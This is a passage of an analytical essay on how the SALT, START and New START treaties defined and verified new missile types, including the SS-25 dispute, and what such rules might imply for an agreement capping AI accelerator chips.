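# Declaring and displaying new weapon types under SALT and START, and what the rules suggest for AI chips

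## Why agreements that limit weapons or chips need a definition of "new"

Between 1972 and 2010 the United States signed a series of agreements with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, to limit their long-range nuclear forces. Four of them show how the rules on new types of missile developed. Two came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and the other two are the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its successor, New START. All four covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres, and missiles launched from submarines. The last three also covered heavy bombers.

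These agreements dealt with missiles by type. A type is a design, such as the American Minuteman III or the Soviet SS-18. A missile's type determined much of what its owner could do with it and how much it counted toward the limits. Both sides kept improving their missiles, so the negotiators needed a rule for changed designs. A version that stayed within the permitted differences from an existing type was only a modification. Larger changes produced a new type, which the agreements treated separately.

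No agreement to limit computing power for artificial intelligence exists, but one that worked by counting chips would run into the same problem. Chip makers release new models every year or two, far faster than any country ever replaced an ICBM, so a limit written for current models would soon need a way to deal with new ones.

### The four agreements

| Agreement | Signature | Entry into force | End |
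|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | Five-year term, to October 1977 |
| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | Never | Intended term ran through 1985; US dropped its limits in May 1986 |
| START | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 5 December 2009 |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 5 February 2026 |

The first of these was a stopgap, set to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. SALT II was to be that fuller agreement. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, and the Senate never took it up again. Each government still said it would keep to the terms as long as the other did. That arrangement lasted until May 1986, when President Reagan, who had accused the Soviet Union of violations,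 said that SALT would no longer guide American decisions about forces, according to the history printed with the treaty text in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

START went more smoothly, although the Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took its place in the treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains. New START followed, and in 2021 the United States and Russia extended it by five years, to February 2026.

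Nothing has replaced it. The Russian daily Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits going and that Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. In late September, DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) relayed a Kremlin complaint that talks had still not begun. So the missile rules no longer bind anyone, and are now a record of what two rivals once managed to agree on.

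### What the rules measure on a missile

A ballistic missile carries its payload on top of a stack of rocket stages, which burn one after another and drop away. START's glossary, the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, defines a stage as a section with its own propulsion that can add more than 1,000 metres per second to the payload's speed. Each stage burns either solid propellant cast into the motor or liquid propellant from tanks. Changing the number of stages or the kind of propellant means building a largely different missile.

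Length and diameter are simple in principle, but the negotiators had to specify whether length included the nose. Launch weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch.

Throw-weight is less obvious and matters more. It is the total weight of what the missile can deliver, including the reentry vehicles that each carry a warhead back through the atmosphere, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys. A missile with a large throw-weight and few warheads has room for more. This worried American negotiators, probably because Soviet missiles had much more throw-weight per warhead than American ones. The US government's commentary on START, which appears as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, gives figures for September 1990. Soviet missiles had a combined throw-weight of 6,626 tonnes for 9,416 counted warheads, or about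 0.7 tonnes per warhead. American missiles had 2,361 tonnes for 8,210 warheads, or about 0.3. Part of that gap is explained by heavier Soviet warheads and less efficient designs rather than room for more warheads, but it still gave the United States a reason to want a separate limit on throw-weight.

### Why the type decides the total

Satellites can photograph a missile silo but can't show how many warheads are on the missile inside, and by the 1970s a missile could carry one or ten. SALT II therefore classified missiles by how their type had been tested. Once either side had flight-tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, including any that carried only one.

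START went further and assigned each missile type a number of warheads. Under this rule, called attribution, every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that number, whatever was actually on it. According to the US commentary, a "warhead" in the treaty is a unit of account, not a physical object. Even an empty launcher counted as if it held its missile.

The effect on the totals was large. By the Arms Control Association's figures for September 1990, the United States had 50 Peacekeeper missiles, which counted for 500 warheads at ten each, and 450 Minuteman IIs, which counted for 450 at one each. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, which counted for 3,080 warheads. They made up about 12 per cent of Soviet missiles and bombers but about 30 per cent of the Soviet warhead total.

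Suppose a state has 100 missiles of a type that counts for ten warheads each, or 1,000 in all. It lengthens the missile slightly, tests it with four warheads, and declares a new type that counts for four. If the other side accepts the claim, the same 100 launchers now count for only 400 warheads. The state can then deploy 600 more elsewhere under its ceiling, even though the lengthened missiles might still be able to carry ten each. START did let each side openly lower the warhead counts for existing types, but it capped those reductions at 1,250 warheads in total. A loose definition of "new" would have let a state get around that cap.

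SALT II allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, so a state that wanted a second had reason to present it as a modification of an old one. The drafters therefore set a low threshold, and a difference of more than five per cent in size or weight made a missile new. START mostly permitted new types, which gave states a reason to claim that a missile was new. According to the US commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, START's definition was intended to require significant effort, including engineering development and flight-testing, before a missile could qualify. How easily something should qualify as new therefore depends on the consequences of qualifying, and these have to be settled first for chips as well.

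### Whether an item is new, and how much it counts for

These two questions are separate, and START handled them with separate rules. They are easy to confuse because the answer to the first often changed the answer to the second under the treaty.

Whether a missile was new depended on comparing its physical characteristics with those of every type declared before it. How much a new type counted for depended mainly on its flight tests: the number was the largest number of reentry vehicles the owner had tested on it. Since a state could keep that number down by testing a big missile with a small load, START added a floor for most new types. The attributed number *N* had to satisfy

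*N* ≥ 0.4 × *T* / *w*, with the right-hand side rounded down,

where *T* is the missile's throw-weight and *w* the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it. The US commentary works through a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms. Forty per cent of 1,100 is 440, which makes 4.4, so the missile counts for at least four warheads even if its owner has only ever tested it with one. The figure of 40 per cent was a compromise. Modern designs devote about half their throw-weight to reentry vehicles, but the Soviet Union argued that some of its own were less efficient and that a higher figure would overcount them.

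The number of warheads attributed to a missile could also change without the missile counting as a new type. In 1987 the two sides attributed seven warheads to the Soviet SS-N-18, a submarine-launched missile. In 1990 the Soviet Union said it had reduced every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the seven-warhead platforms. START listed the missile at three, and nobody claimed that it had become a new missile.

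The counting rules were partly the result of bargaining. Under START I, the first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, though each could carry up to 20. The Soviet equivalents counted as eight and could carry up to 16. New START stopped assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and instead counted the warheads actually on them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes. The parties still kept a database of weapons by type, so they still had to classify weapons after changing how they counted warheads.

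### How each side checked

SALT relied on national technical means, the treaties' phrase for a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts. For the United States, these included a radar on Shemya Island in Alaska, as well as ships and aircraft that monitored missile tests. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment and not to deliberately hide things from it.

Photographs show a missile's length and diameter fairly well. Throw-weight is harder to determine, so each side listened to the other's telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground or records during a test flight. An analyst who knows how fast a missile accelerates at each point in its flight can work out a good deal about its weight. SALT II banned encrypting telemetry only where this would impede verification, which let each side decide whether its own encryption was allowed. START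 was stricter, requiring the testing side to broadcast its measurements, with narrow exceptions, and then hand over the tapes.

Verification could fail entirely when two types of weapon looked alike from a distance. The Soviet SS-16, an ICBM, appeared to share components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that SALT II did not limit. Telling deployments of the two apart would have been very difficult, so the United States obtained a ban on the SS-16. A ban is a blunt solution and is possible only when one side is willing to give up a weapon.

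Under SALT II, both sides also declared how many weapons they had, but the United States did not rely on the declaration for verification. START's data memorandum added technical characteristics for each type, and both sides updated it in full every six months. Inspectors could check the entries at an exhibition, a scheduled showing where they viewed and measured the weapon. An entry did not by itself commit the other side to accepting it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* notes that either party could challenge most of the figures later.

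Disagreements went to a consultative commission, a standing body of delegates from both sides. SALT had the Standing Consultative Commission, START the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The two sides could argue their cases there, but there was no judge to decide between them. According to the US commentary on START, if one side deployed a weapon and the other objected, the deploying side had to try to resolve the matter but did not have to hold back the weapon in the meantime.

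### An accelerator in the same terms

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Its working part is the die, a single piece of processed silicon. Customers buy the finished package, which may hold several dies along with stacks of memory. Counting "chips" therefore requires choosing between dies and packages. If packages are the unit, a maker can put two dies in a package that used to hold one without changing the count. Missile negotiators faced a similar problem when one launcher began to carry several warheads.

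The main measure of an accelerator is its arithmetic speed, in operations per second. This speed depends on the precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. Many accelerators run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. American export controls account for this with Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits has a TPP of 16,000 at either precision.

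Two chips with the same arithmetic speed can differ considerably in usefulness, depending on the job, because memory and the links between chips also matter. Memory capacity limits how large a model, or part of a model, a chip can hold. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the arithmetic units. It often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model, since the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. The links between chips matter most in training, where thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly exchange results.

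The comparison between chips and missiles is weakest on observation, because new chips are harder to observe. A missile that can lift more usually has to be bigger, and its owner has to test it in flight, where others can watch. A faster chip can be the same size as a slower one, and it can be tested out of sight. A maker can also disable part of a die and sell the result as a separate, slower model that looks identical from outside. Satellite images can show a large data centre and perhaps help estimate its power supply, but they cannot show which model of chip is in the racks.

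### Why a cap on chips would have to classify them

If an agreement allows each country 100,000 accelerators but has no rules about models, a country can replace each old chip with a new one without ever breaching the limit. Replacing them all with chips two and a half times as fast would raise its computing power by 150 per cent.

The obvious fix is to attribute a number of units to each chip according to its model. If the old model counts as 1 unit and the faster one as 2.5, 100,000 of the faster chips count as 250,000 units. But the maker then gains by describing the faster chip as a revision of the old one, which is the same temptation that existed under SALT II, and someone has to decide whether the chip is a revision.

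The agreement could instead follow New START and count what is actually there, by adding up the measured performance of every chip. I doubt this would avoid the problem, but it would reduce it.

Inspectors could not test several hundred thousand chips one at a time. They would test a few samples and apply the result to every chip of the same model, so the agreement would again need a rule for what counts as "the same model."

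Whether a chip is new would not always determine how much it counts toward a cap. If a maker keeps the die, and with it the arithmetic speed, but doubles the memory, the chip counts the same as before under a cap based on arithmetic speed. But it can hold a model twice as large, which another government might well want to know. An agreement could reasonably call that chip new, require the maker's government to declare it, and leave its count unchanged.

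## SALT I and SALT II: from an undefined term to a five per cent test

In April 1973, eleven months after signing the SALT I Interim Agreement, the Soviet Union began flight-testing a missile the United States called the SS-19. By early 1975 it was replacing a smaller missile, the SS-11. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a study critical of Soviet conduct, put the SS-11's volume at 69 cubic metres and the SS-19's at about 100, roughly 45 per cent more. American negotiators had tried to rule out this kind of substitution in 1972, but failed because the two sides never agreed on what made a missile "heavy".

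### The limit on heavy missiles in SALT I

The Interim Agreement froze the number of ICBM launchers. The United States then had 1,054, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618 in service or under construction. A freeze on launchers alone would have let either side put a bigger missile in every silo. The United States was worried about the SS-9, then the largest missile in the Soviet force, according to the official history that the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces. Article II therefore barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for newer "heavy" ones, but it did not define "light" or "heavy".

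In the SALT I negotiations, the United States wanted to count any missile above 70 cubic metres, roughly the size of the SS-11, as heavy. Sidney Graybeal, who worked on the negotiations and later led the American side of the Standing Consultative Commission, described the attempt in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He thought the Soviet side refused because it already knew how big the SS-19 would be.

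On 26 May 1972, the last day of the talks, the American delegation issued a unilateral statement that it would consider any ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM in service (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972). The Soviet delegation had made clear that it did not agree.

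The two sides did agree not to "significantly" increase the dimensions of their silos, and both understood this to limit any increase to 10 to 15 per cent. Henry Kissinger later told other senior officials that Brezhnev had at one point agreed to allow no increase, according to a record in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

Even this rule left room for argument, because a silo has two dimensions. If its depth grows by a fraction *a* and its diameter by a fraction *b*, its volume grows by a factor of

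(1 + *a*) × (1 + *b*)².

Making a silo 15 per cent deeper increases its volume by 15 per cent, making it 15 per cent wider increases it by 32 per cent, and doing both increases it by 52 per cent. Paul Nitze, another American negotiator, told Congress in 1972 that the limit applied to one dimension or some combination of the two, and did not allow the full increase in both. The agreed wording did not settle the point, but SALT II later did by capping the increase in a silo's volume at 32 per cent, the same increase as making it 15 per cent wider.

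Graybeal said that the silo rule kept an SS-9 out of an SS-11 silo, but that nobody working on the rule should have expected it to stop the SS-19. A missile does not fill its silo, so designers can enlarge the missile by more than they enlarge the silo. American intelligence did not find that the Soviet Union had exceeded the silo limit. An agreement on AI chips that limited only the floor space or power supply of data centres would have the same weakness, because owners could install faster chips in the same building.

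The SS-19 did not violate the agreement. The State Department said so in 1979, and the Heritage Foundation conceded that the new Soviet missiles had violated only an American idea of the agreement's spirit. Some in Congress complained instead that the SS-19 violated the agreement as officials had presented it to them, since some officials had suggested that the American statement would limit the size of light missiles. Graybeal answered that a presentation to Congress cannot change what the other side has signed, which seems right.

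The United States took almost two years to raise the matter. The CIA's Raymond McCrory told the senators that analysts could not work out the SS-19's volume with any precision until well after the first test, and Graybeal added that officials then disagreed about how to proceed. They raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission in early 1975 but soon dropped it there because the SALT II negotiators were working on the same definition. Graybeal did not want to negotiate in two places and risk having to trade twice for the same concession.

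### How SALT II defined a heavy missile

An American paper from November 1975, held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still listed the definition of a heavy ICBM among the unresolved issues. The 1979 treaty compared missiles by weight instead of volume. An ICBM was heavy if its launch weight or its throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when they signed. The accompanying statements, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, identify that missile as the SS-19, which the United States had wanted to classify as heavy.

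The treaty used the SS-19 as the dividing line between light and heavy missiles but gave no weight for it, and only the Soviet Union could weigh one. The United States announced that it would limit its own new light missile to a launch weight of 90,000 kilograms and a throw-weight of 3,600 kilograms. Senator John Glenn was uneasy that the Soviet side had said nothing about these figures. McCrory replied that they applied to the American missile and were not meant to describe the Soviet one.

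### Why each side got one new type

Even a firm line between light and heavy missiles would have let both sides replace every light missile with a better light missile. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wanted to slow such improvements. In testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), he said that limits on quality would delay the day when Soviet missiles could threaten American Minuteman silos, but he did not promise that they would prevent it.

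A document recording the outline that the two governments had agreed at Vladivostok in 1974 already listed limits on new types, according to the Aerospace Corporation. But Vance told the senators that the Vladivostok agreement had contained no controls on the quality of ICBMs, so the entry was probably little more than a heading.

The Carter administration first proposed banning all new types of ICBM, and the Soviet Union refused. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) recounts that they compromised by allowing each side one new type. This let the United States go ahead with the MX, later deployed as the Peacekeeper. The Soviet Union had to choose between a new missile with several warheads and one with a single warhead. Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, later described the limit as only "a gesture" toward the restrictions on quality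 that Washington had hoped for.

Earle's description fits the terms. The United States did not give up any ICBM it was about to build, and the limit did not cover new submarine-launched missiles. The limit constrained the Soviet Union more, which had to choose between two designs. It also ruled out any new type of heavy ICBM, because the one exception was for a light missile.

### The five per cent test

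Article IV(9) banned the flight-testing and deployment of new types of ICBM, apart from that one exception. A type was new if neither side had flight-tested it by 1 May 1979. Because both sides would keep modifying their existing missiles, an agreed statement listed the changes that made a missile count as a new type.

| Characteristic | Change that made the missile new |
|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change |
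| Propellant in any stage | A switch between liquid and solid |
| Length | More than 5 per cent |
| Largest diameter | More than 5 per cent |
| Launch weight | More than 5 per cent |
| Throw-weight | More than 5 per cent |

Any one of these changes was enough to make a missile a new type, and decreases counted as well as increases. The limits also reinforced one another. A missile that is 5 per cent longer and 5 per cent wider has almost 16 per cent more volume, but its owner could not fill all the extra space with propellant, because the launch weight could rise by only 5 per cent.

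The test always compared a modified missile with the missiles of May 1979. If a state enlarged a missile by 4 per cent and later by another 4 per cent, the result was 8.2 per cent larger than the original and therefore counted as new. If each version had become the baseline for the next, a state could have reached any size in small steps.

The list does not include accuracy. Vance had named the accuracy of Soviet warheads as one of the main threats to the Minuteman silos, yet a state could fit a much better guidance system to an old missile without the missile counting as a new type. The negotiators chose characteristics that the other side had some hope of observing from a distance, and guidance was not among them.

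To limit warheads, a separate rule barred each side from testing or deploying an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles than it had carried in tests by May 1979, which meant six for the SS-19 and ten for the much larger SS-18. The rule also counted the manoeuvres a missile makes to aim and release each reentry vehicle, even if it released nothing, to stop a state from practising the release of more reentry vehicles than the limit allowed.

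### Fixing the design of the permitted new type

The one new type had no 1979 version to match, so the treaty needed another baseline. It let the design vary during early testing and then fixed it in stages:

1. The first launch fixed the number of stages and the kind of propellant in each.
2. The cut-off came at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment began if that was earlier. After it, length, largest diameter, launch weight and throw-weight could not differ by more than 5 per cent from the values established by then.
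3. Over the last twelve launches before the cut-off, no value could differ by more than 10 per cent from the value on any other of those launches.

In a full programme of 25 launches, designers therefore had 13 in which they could change the missile's size and weight freely, provided that it stayed light. The other 12 launches had to be similar, so designers could not test a range of sizes up to the end and then pick the one they preferred. The similar launches also gave the other side 12 chances to measure nearly the same missile.

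The new type could also never carry more reentry vehicles than it had carried in tests by the cut-off, and in no case more than ten.

The testing side had to give prompt notice of the dates of the first launch and the cut-off launch, but it did not have to state any of the values that the cut-off fixed. The treaty also did not explain how to derive a single "established" value from twelve launches that could differ by up to 10 per cent.

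Chip makers also test samples before volume production, so an agreement could fix a chip's declared values at a similar point. The 5 per cent threshold would transfer less well, because a new generation of accelerators usually improves on the last by far more than that, and nearly every release would count as new. That would work if new chips only had to be declared, but not if each country were allowed only one new chip.

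### Exceptions for lighter loads

States sometimes fly a missile with less than its full load. Without an exception, removing a few reentry vehicles could cut the throw-weight by more than 5 per cent and make an existing missile count as a forbidden new type. SALT II therefore did not count decreases in launch weight or throw-weight caused by carrying fewer reentry vehicles or decoys than the type had carried in earlier tests.

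A missile with a lighter load also needs less propellant to reach the same range. The treaty allowed this reduction in propellant too, but only if the missile also carried fewer reentry vehicles or decoys, and only if these reductions accounted for the whole decrease in weight. Both exceptions applied to the old types and to the one new type, and neither covered an increase.

### An invented missile

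Suppose that by May 1979 a state had tested a missile with two liquid-fuelled stages and four reentry vehicles of 250 kilograms each. It now builds a larger version with the same number of stages and the same propellant.

| | Old missile | Larger version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20.0 m | 20.8 m | +4% |
| Largest diameter | 2.00 m | 2.06 m | +3% |
| Launch weight | 80,000 kg | 83,200 kg | +4% |
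| Throw-weight | 2,000 kg | 2,120 kg | +6% |

The larger version is a new type only because of its throw-weight. If its designers cut the throw-weight by 20 kilograms, to 2,100, the increase over the old figure would be exactly 5 per cent and the missile would remain a modification.

Suppose the state keeps the old missile but removes two of its reentry vehicles. The throw-weight falls by 25 per cent, to 1,500 kilograms, which the exception allows. The state may also remove 6,000 kilograms of propellant, reducing the launch weight to 73,500 kilograms, about 8 per cent below the original. If it removes the same propellant but keeps all four reentry vehicles and all the decoys, the launch weight falls by only 7.5 per cent, to 74,000 kilograms. The missile is then a new type, despite the smaller drop, because the exception doesn't apply.

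The state could instead use its one permitted new type on the larger version. Suppose its throw-weight ranges from 2,050 to 2,240 kilograms over the last twelve launches before the cut-off. The highest value is about 9 per cent above the lowest, so the launches pass. If both sides accept 2,120 kilograms as the established value, later missiles must stay between 2,014 and 2,226 kilograms. The launch at 2,240 kilograms, one of the twelve used to set those limits, would fall outside them.

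The other side would find it hard to tell a throw-weight of 2,100 kilograms from one of 2,120. A telemetry estimate that could be wrong by 10 per cent would not be good enough, and the old missile's throw-weight might also be an estimate.

### What neither side had to declare

The treaty came with an agreed data base, but it could not help with this problem. These are the declarations that the two sides made on the day they signed, 18 June 1979, as the American Presidency Project reproduces them:

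| Category | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Of these, fixed launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Of these, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Of these, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Of these, equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 3 | 0 |

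Three more categories covered ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, and both sides declared zero in each. The data base did not break launchers down by missile type, and it held no lengths, diameters or weights. The treaty did not provide for exhibitions either, so neither side could measure the other's missiles directly. According to the Washington Post, the Soviet Union would not disclose its missiles' specifications, so the United States had to rely on observation and telemetry.

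A test missile typically sent its data, called telemetry, over 40 to 60 channels, and since the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had encrypted some of them. For several years, American negotiators had instructions not to mention telemetry, because doing so might reveal what American listening posts could pick up. Eventually a Soviet negotiator brought it up. The United States did not propose a complete ban on encryption because its negotiators thought the Soviet side would never accept one.

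In SALT II, the two sides agreed to ban encryption that impeded verification. According to the Washington Post, American officials admitted that deciding when encryption did so was a "judgment call".

Graybeal defended the vagueness. An exact list of the channels that had to stay open would have told the Soviet Union which data the United States depended on, and a precise limit can encourage the other side to design around it. A general rule let the United States challenge whatever it found worrying, though the Soviet Union was also free to reject the challenge. Soviet encryption reportedly increased sharply around 1981. Earle thought this happened because the United States had made clear that it would not ratify the treaty.

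Such disagreements went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. Under SALT II, it could consider questions about compliance, ambiguous situations and unintentional interference with verification, agree procedures for dismantling weapons, and discuss amendments. But each side supplied information voluntarily, so the commission could not make either government reveal a missile's weight.

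The Senate Intelligence Committee expected the Soviet Union to exploit any ambiguity in SALT II as far as it could, but still considered the commission a valuable place to resolve disputes. The record under SALT I gives some support to both views. Procedures agreed in 1974 gave the Soviet Union four months to dismantle an old launcher once the submarine carrying its replacement began sea trials. By early 1976, the Soviet Union had missed the deadline for 41 launchers. It admitted this before the United States raised the matter, and agreed to send no more such submarines on sea trials until it caught up. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this was the only clear Soviet violation he knew of.

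In that case, both sides could count the launchers and the months. Article IV(9) also contained exact numbers, but applying them to an altered missile required knowing the throw-weight of both that missile and the one it came from. The treaty did not require either side to state these figures, and the two governments later disagreed about both in their dispute over the SS-25.

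## The SS-25: a modified old missile or a forbidden new one?

In late October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a new ICBM from Plesetsk, a launch centre in northern Russia. The missile, which the United States called the SS-24, burned solid propellant and carried ten warheads. Soviet officials told the United States that this was the one new type of ICBM SALT II allowed them.

On 8 February 1983 the Soviet Union tested another missile from Plesetsk, the SS-25. It was smaller, carried one warhead and could travel on a truck. In *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25*, a memorandum for the State Department's second-ranking official, Timbie (1985) compared the SS-24 to the American MX and the SS-25 to the much older Minuteman II.

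If the SS-25 was also a new type, testing it broke the limit. The Soviet Union gave no explanation until American officials asked for one, then said the SS-25 was a modernised version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s.

### Why the SS-13

The Soviet Union first tested the SS-13 in 1965 and deployed only 60 because of problems with its guidance system and solid-fuel motors. This history comes from *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), a sceptical review of the American accusations by the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied for arms control.

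The SS-25 could pass as a modification if it was close enough to any one of the ICBMs that SALT II used as its baseline. It had three solid-fuel stages, which ruled out most Soviet ICBMs because they used liquid fuel. Timbie listed three earlier Soviet solid-fuel missiles of about the same size: the SS-13, the SS-16 and the SS-20. SALT II banned the SS-16, and the SS-20 was not an ICBM, so only the SS-13 could serve as the baseline.

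American officials also wondered whether the SS-25 was descended from the SS-16. In February 1985 Reagan signed a directive, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), ordering further study of whether the SS-25 was consistent with the SS-16 ban.

The Federation suspected that Soviet negotiators had planned to use the SS-13 all along. After the two sides settled on the five per cent rule in 1978, the Soviet delegation suddenly proposed that the rule restrict only increases in size. American analysts guessed that Moscow wanted room for two new missiles, a medium-sized one with several warheads and a small one with a single warhead. The proposal failed, but the Soviet Union tested such a pair four years later. This gives the suspicion some support, though the Federation had no Soviet document showing that anyone had the SS-13 in mind in 1978.

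Some analysts thought the Soviet Union could also defend the SS-25 as a version of the SS-24, since SALT II let the permitted new type vary during early testing. The Federation dismissed this argument for as long as Moscow itself called the missile an SS-13. The defence would not have worked for long anyway, because the launches just before the design cut-off had to be similar, and the SS-24 carried ten warheads while the SS-25 was much smaller and carried one.

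The Federation pointed out that the United States could have avoided the argument by listing in the treaty which old Soviet missiles were eligible for modernisation. A chip agreement would need such a rule even more, because chip makers have dozens of old models. A maker free to pick any of them as the ancestor of a new chip could probably find one close enough for the new chip to count as a modification. The agreement could require the maker to name the ancestor in advance and allow the new chip to be compared only with that model.

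### From a probable violation to a definite one

In early 1983 American officials said privately that the SS-25 differed substantially from the SS-13 in dimensions and throw-weight. Reagan was more cautious in public. On 23 March, after a review by several government agencies, he said it was "difficult to establish and have hard and fast evidence" of a treaty violation.

Ten months later he sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance. It called the SS-25 a "probable violation" of the limit of one new type and described the evidence as "somewhat ambiguous", according to the summary published by the Reagan Library (1984). By then the Soviet Union had flown the missile only a few times.

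In February 1985, Reagan dropped the word "probable" and told Congress in a letter, published by the Reagan Library (1985), that the Soviet Union had violated the limit. His directive of the same month cited "convincing evidence" from two years of testing, but neither document gave a measurement.

By March 1985 the American case rested on throw-weight, the only ground Timbie mentioned. One ground was enough under the five per cent rule. Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's adviser on arms control, argued more loosely that October that the SS-25 "doesn't look anything like the SS-13", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. The treaty test covered measurements such as length and diameter, not general appearance. If either had clearly differed by more than five per cent, the United States could have relied on that and avoided a harder argument about weight.

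The next report came on 23 December 1985. According to the passage quoted in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, it listed SALT II among the agreements that the Soviet Union had violated and used "likely" only for a treaty on nuclear tests. In his covering letter, Reagan (1985) told Congress that the detailed classified version would be especially useful, but outsiders could not use that version to check the finding.

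By June 1986, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had said publicly that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 per cent greater than the SS-13's, the Washington Post reported. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had put the SS-13's throw-weight too low and the SS-25's too high. He cited technical reasons, which the United States rejected.

All these findings concerned SALT II, which the United States had never ratified. The January 1984 report argued that until 1981, international law had obliged both countries not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they had signed and might still ratify. After the United States made clear in 1981 that it would not ratify SALT II, the report said, each side had only a political commitment to respect the terms. The SS-25 first flew in 1983, so the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking only a political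 commitment. The Federation called it "a tricky business" to charge another state with violating a treaty that one has refused to ratify.

### The weight of the reentry vehicle

The Soviet Union exposed itself to another charge by calling the SS-25 a modified SS-13, because SALT II restricted existing types of ICBM. If such a missile carried a single reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it, often called a bus, the reentry vehicle had to weigh at least half of the missile's throw-weight.

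The rule was meant to stop a state from quickly converting single-warhead missiles to carry several. Reentry vehicles usually made up half the throw-weight of American and Soviet missiles. Suppose a state tests a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, carrying a single 200-kilogram reentry vehicle, a 400-kilogram bus and 400 kilograms of ballast. The state could later replace the ballast with two more reentry vehicles. If the single reentry vehicle weighed 500 kilograms instead, the missile could not carry a second one of the same weight.

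American intelligence reportedly estimated that the SS-25's reentry vehicle made up 40 to 50 per cent of the missile's throw-weight. The January 1984 report, relying on the only test for which it had data, said the SS-25 would break the 50 per cent rule even if the United States accepted the Soviet account of the missile.

The two American charges could not both be true. The 50 per cent rule applied only to existing types, so a new SS-25 could not break it, and a modified missile did not break the limit on new types. If the reentry vehicle weighed less than half of the missile's throw-weight, the Soviet Union had broken one of the two rules, but not both. Reagan's letters to Congress obscured this. The first listed the rule on modernised missiles as violated and the limit on new types as probably violated, and the second listed both as violated.

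The Soviet Union answered that the reentry vehicle did weigh more than half of the throw-weight. It implied that the missile's test flights had carried a lighter instrument package instead of the real reentry vehicle. After four or five flights, the United States could not rule this out.

But this answer made the Soviet position on new types harder to defend. Suppose that the United States measures a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms in a test, with 450 kilograms in the instrument package and 550 in everything else. For the real reentry vehicle to make up at least half of the total, it must weigh at least 550 kilograms. The throw-weight in service is then at least 1,100 kilograms, which widens the throw-weight gap between the SS-25 and the SS-13. The Soviet Union could avoid this problem only by also showing that the Americans had overestimated the weight of the other equipment, which may be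 part of what Akhromeyev meant.

SALT II had a looser rule for single-warhead missiles without a bus. Their reentry vehicle only had to weigh as much as the lightest one on any ICBM with several independently aimed warheads. Some American officials expected Moscow to claim that this rule covered the SS-25 because its supposed ancestor, the SS-13, had no bus. The Federation thought that the SS-25 would have passed under this rule, but Moscow never made the claim, which would have been weak because the SS-25 itself carried a bus.

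The Federation also doubted that a breach of the 50 per cent rule would have mattered much. Even if the reentry vehicle took up only 40 per cent of the throw-weight, a second one of the same weight would have left just 20 per cent for the bus and everything else. Lighter reentry vehicles might have fitted, and the early 1987 White House directive on ending the SALT limits predicted tests of a new version of the SS-25 that could carry several warheads. In January 2009 Russia's 180 deployed SS-25s still counted as carrying one warhead each, according to the State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009).

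### Old test data and encrypted telemetry

To show that the SS-25 was new, the United States needed the throw-weights of two missiles, and it had trouble with both.
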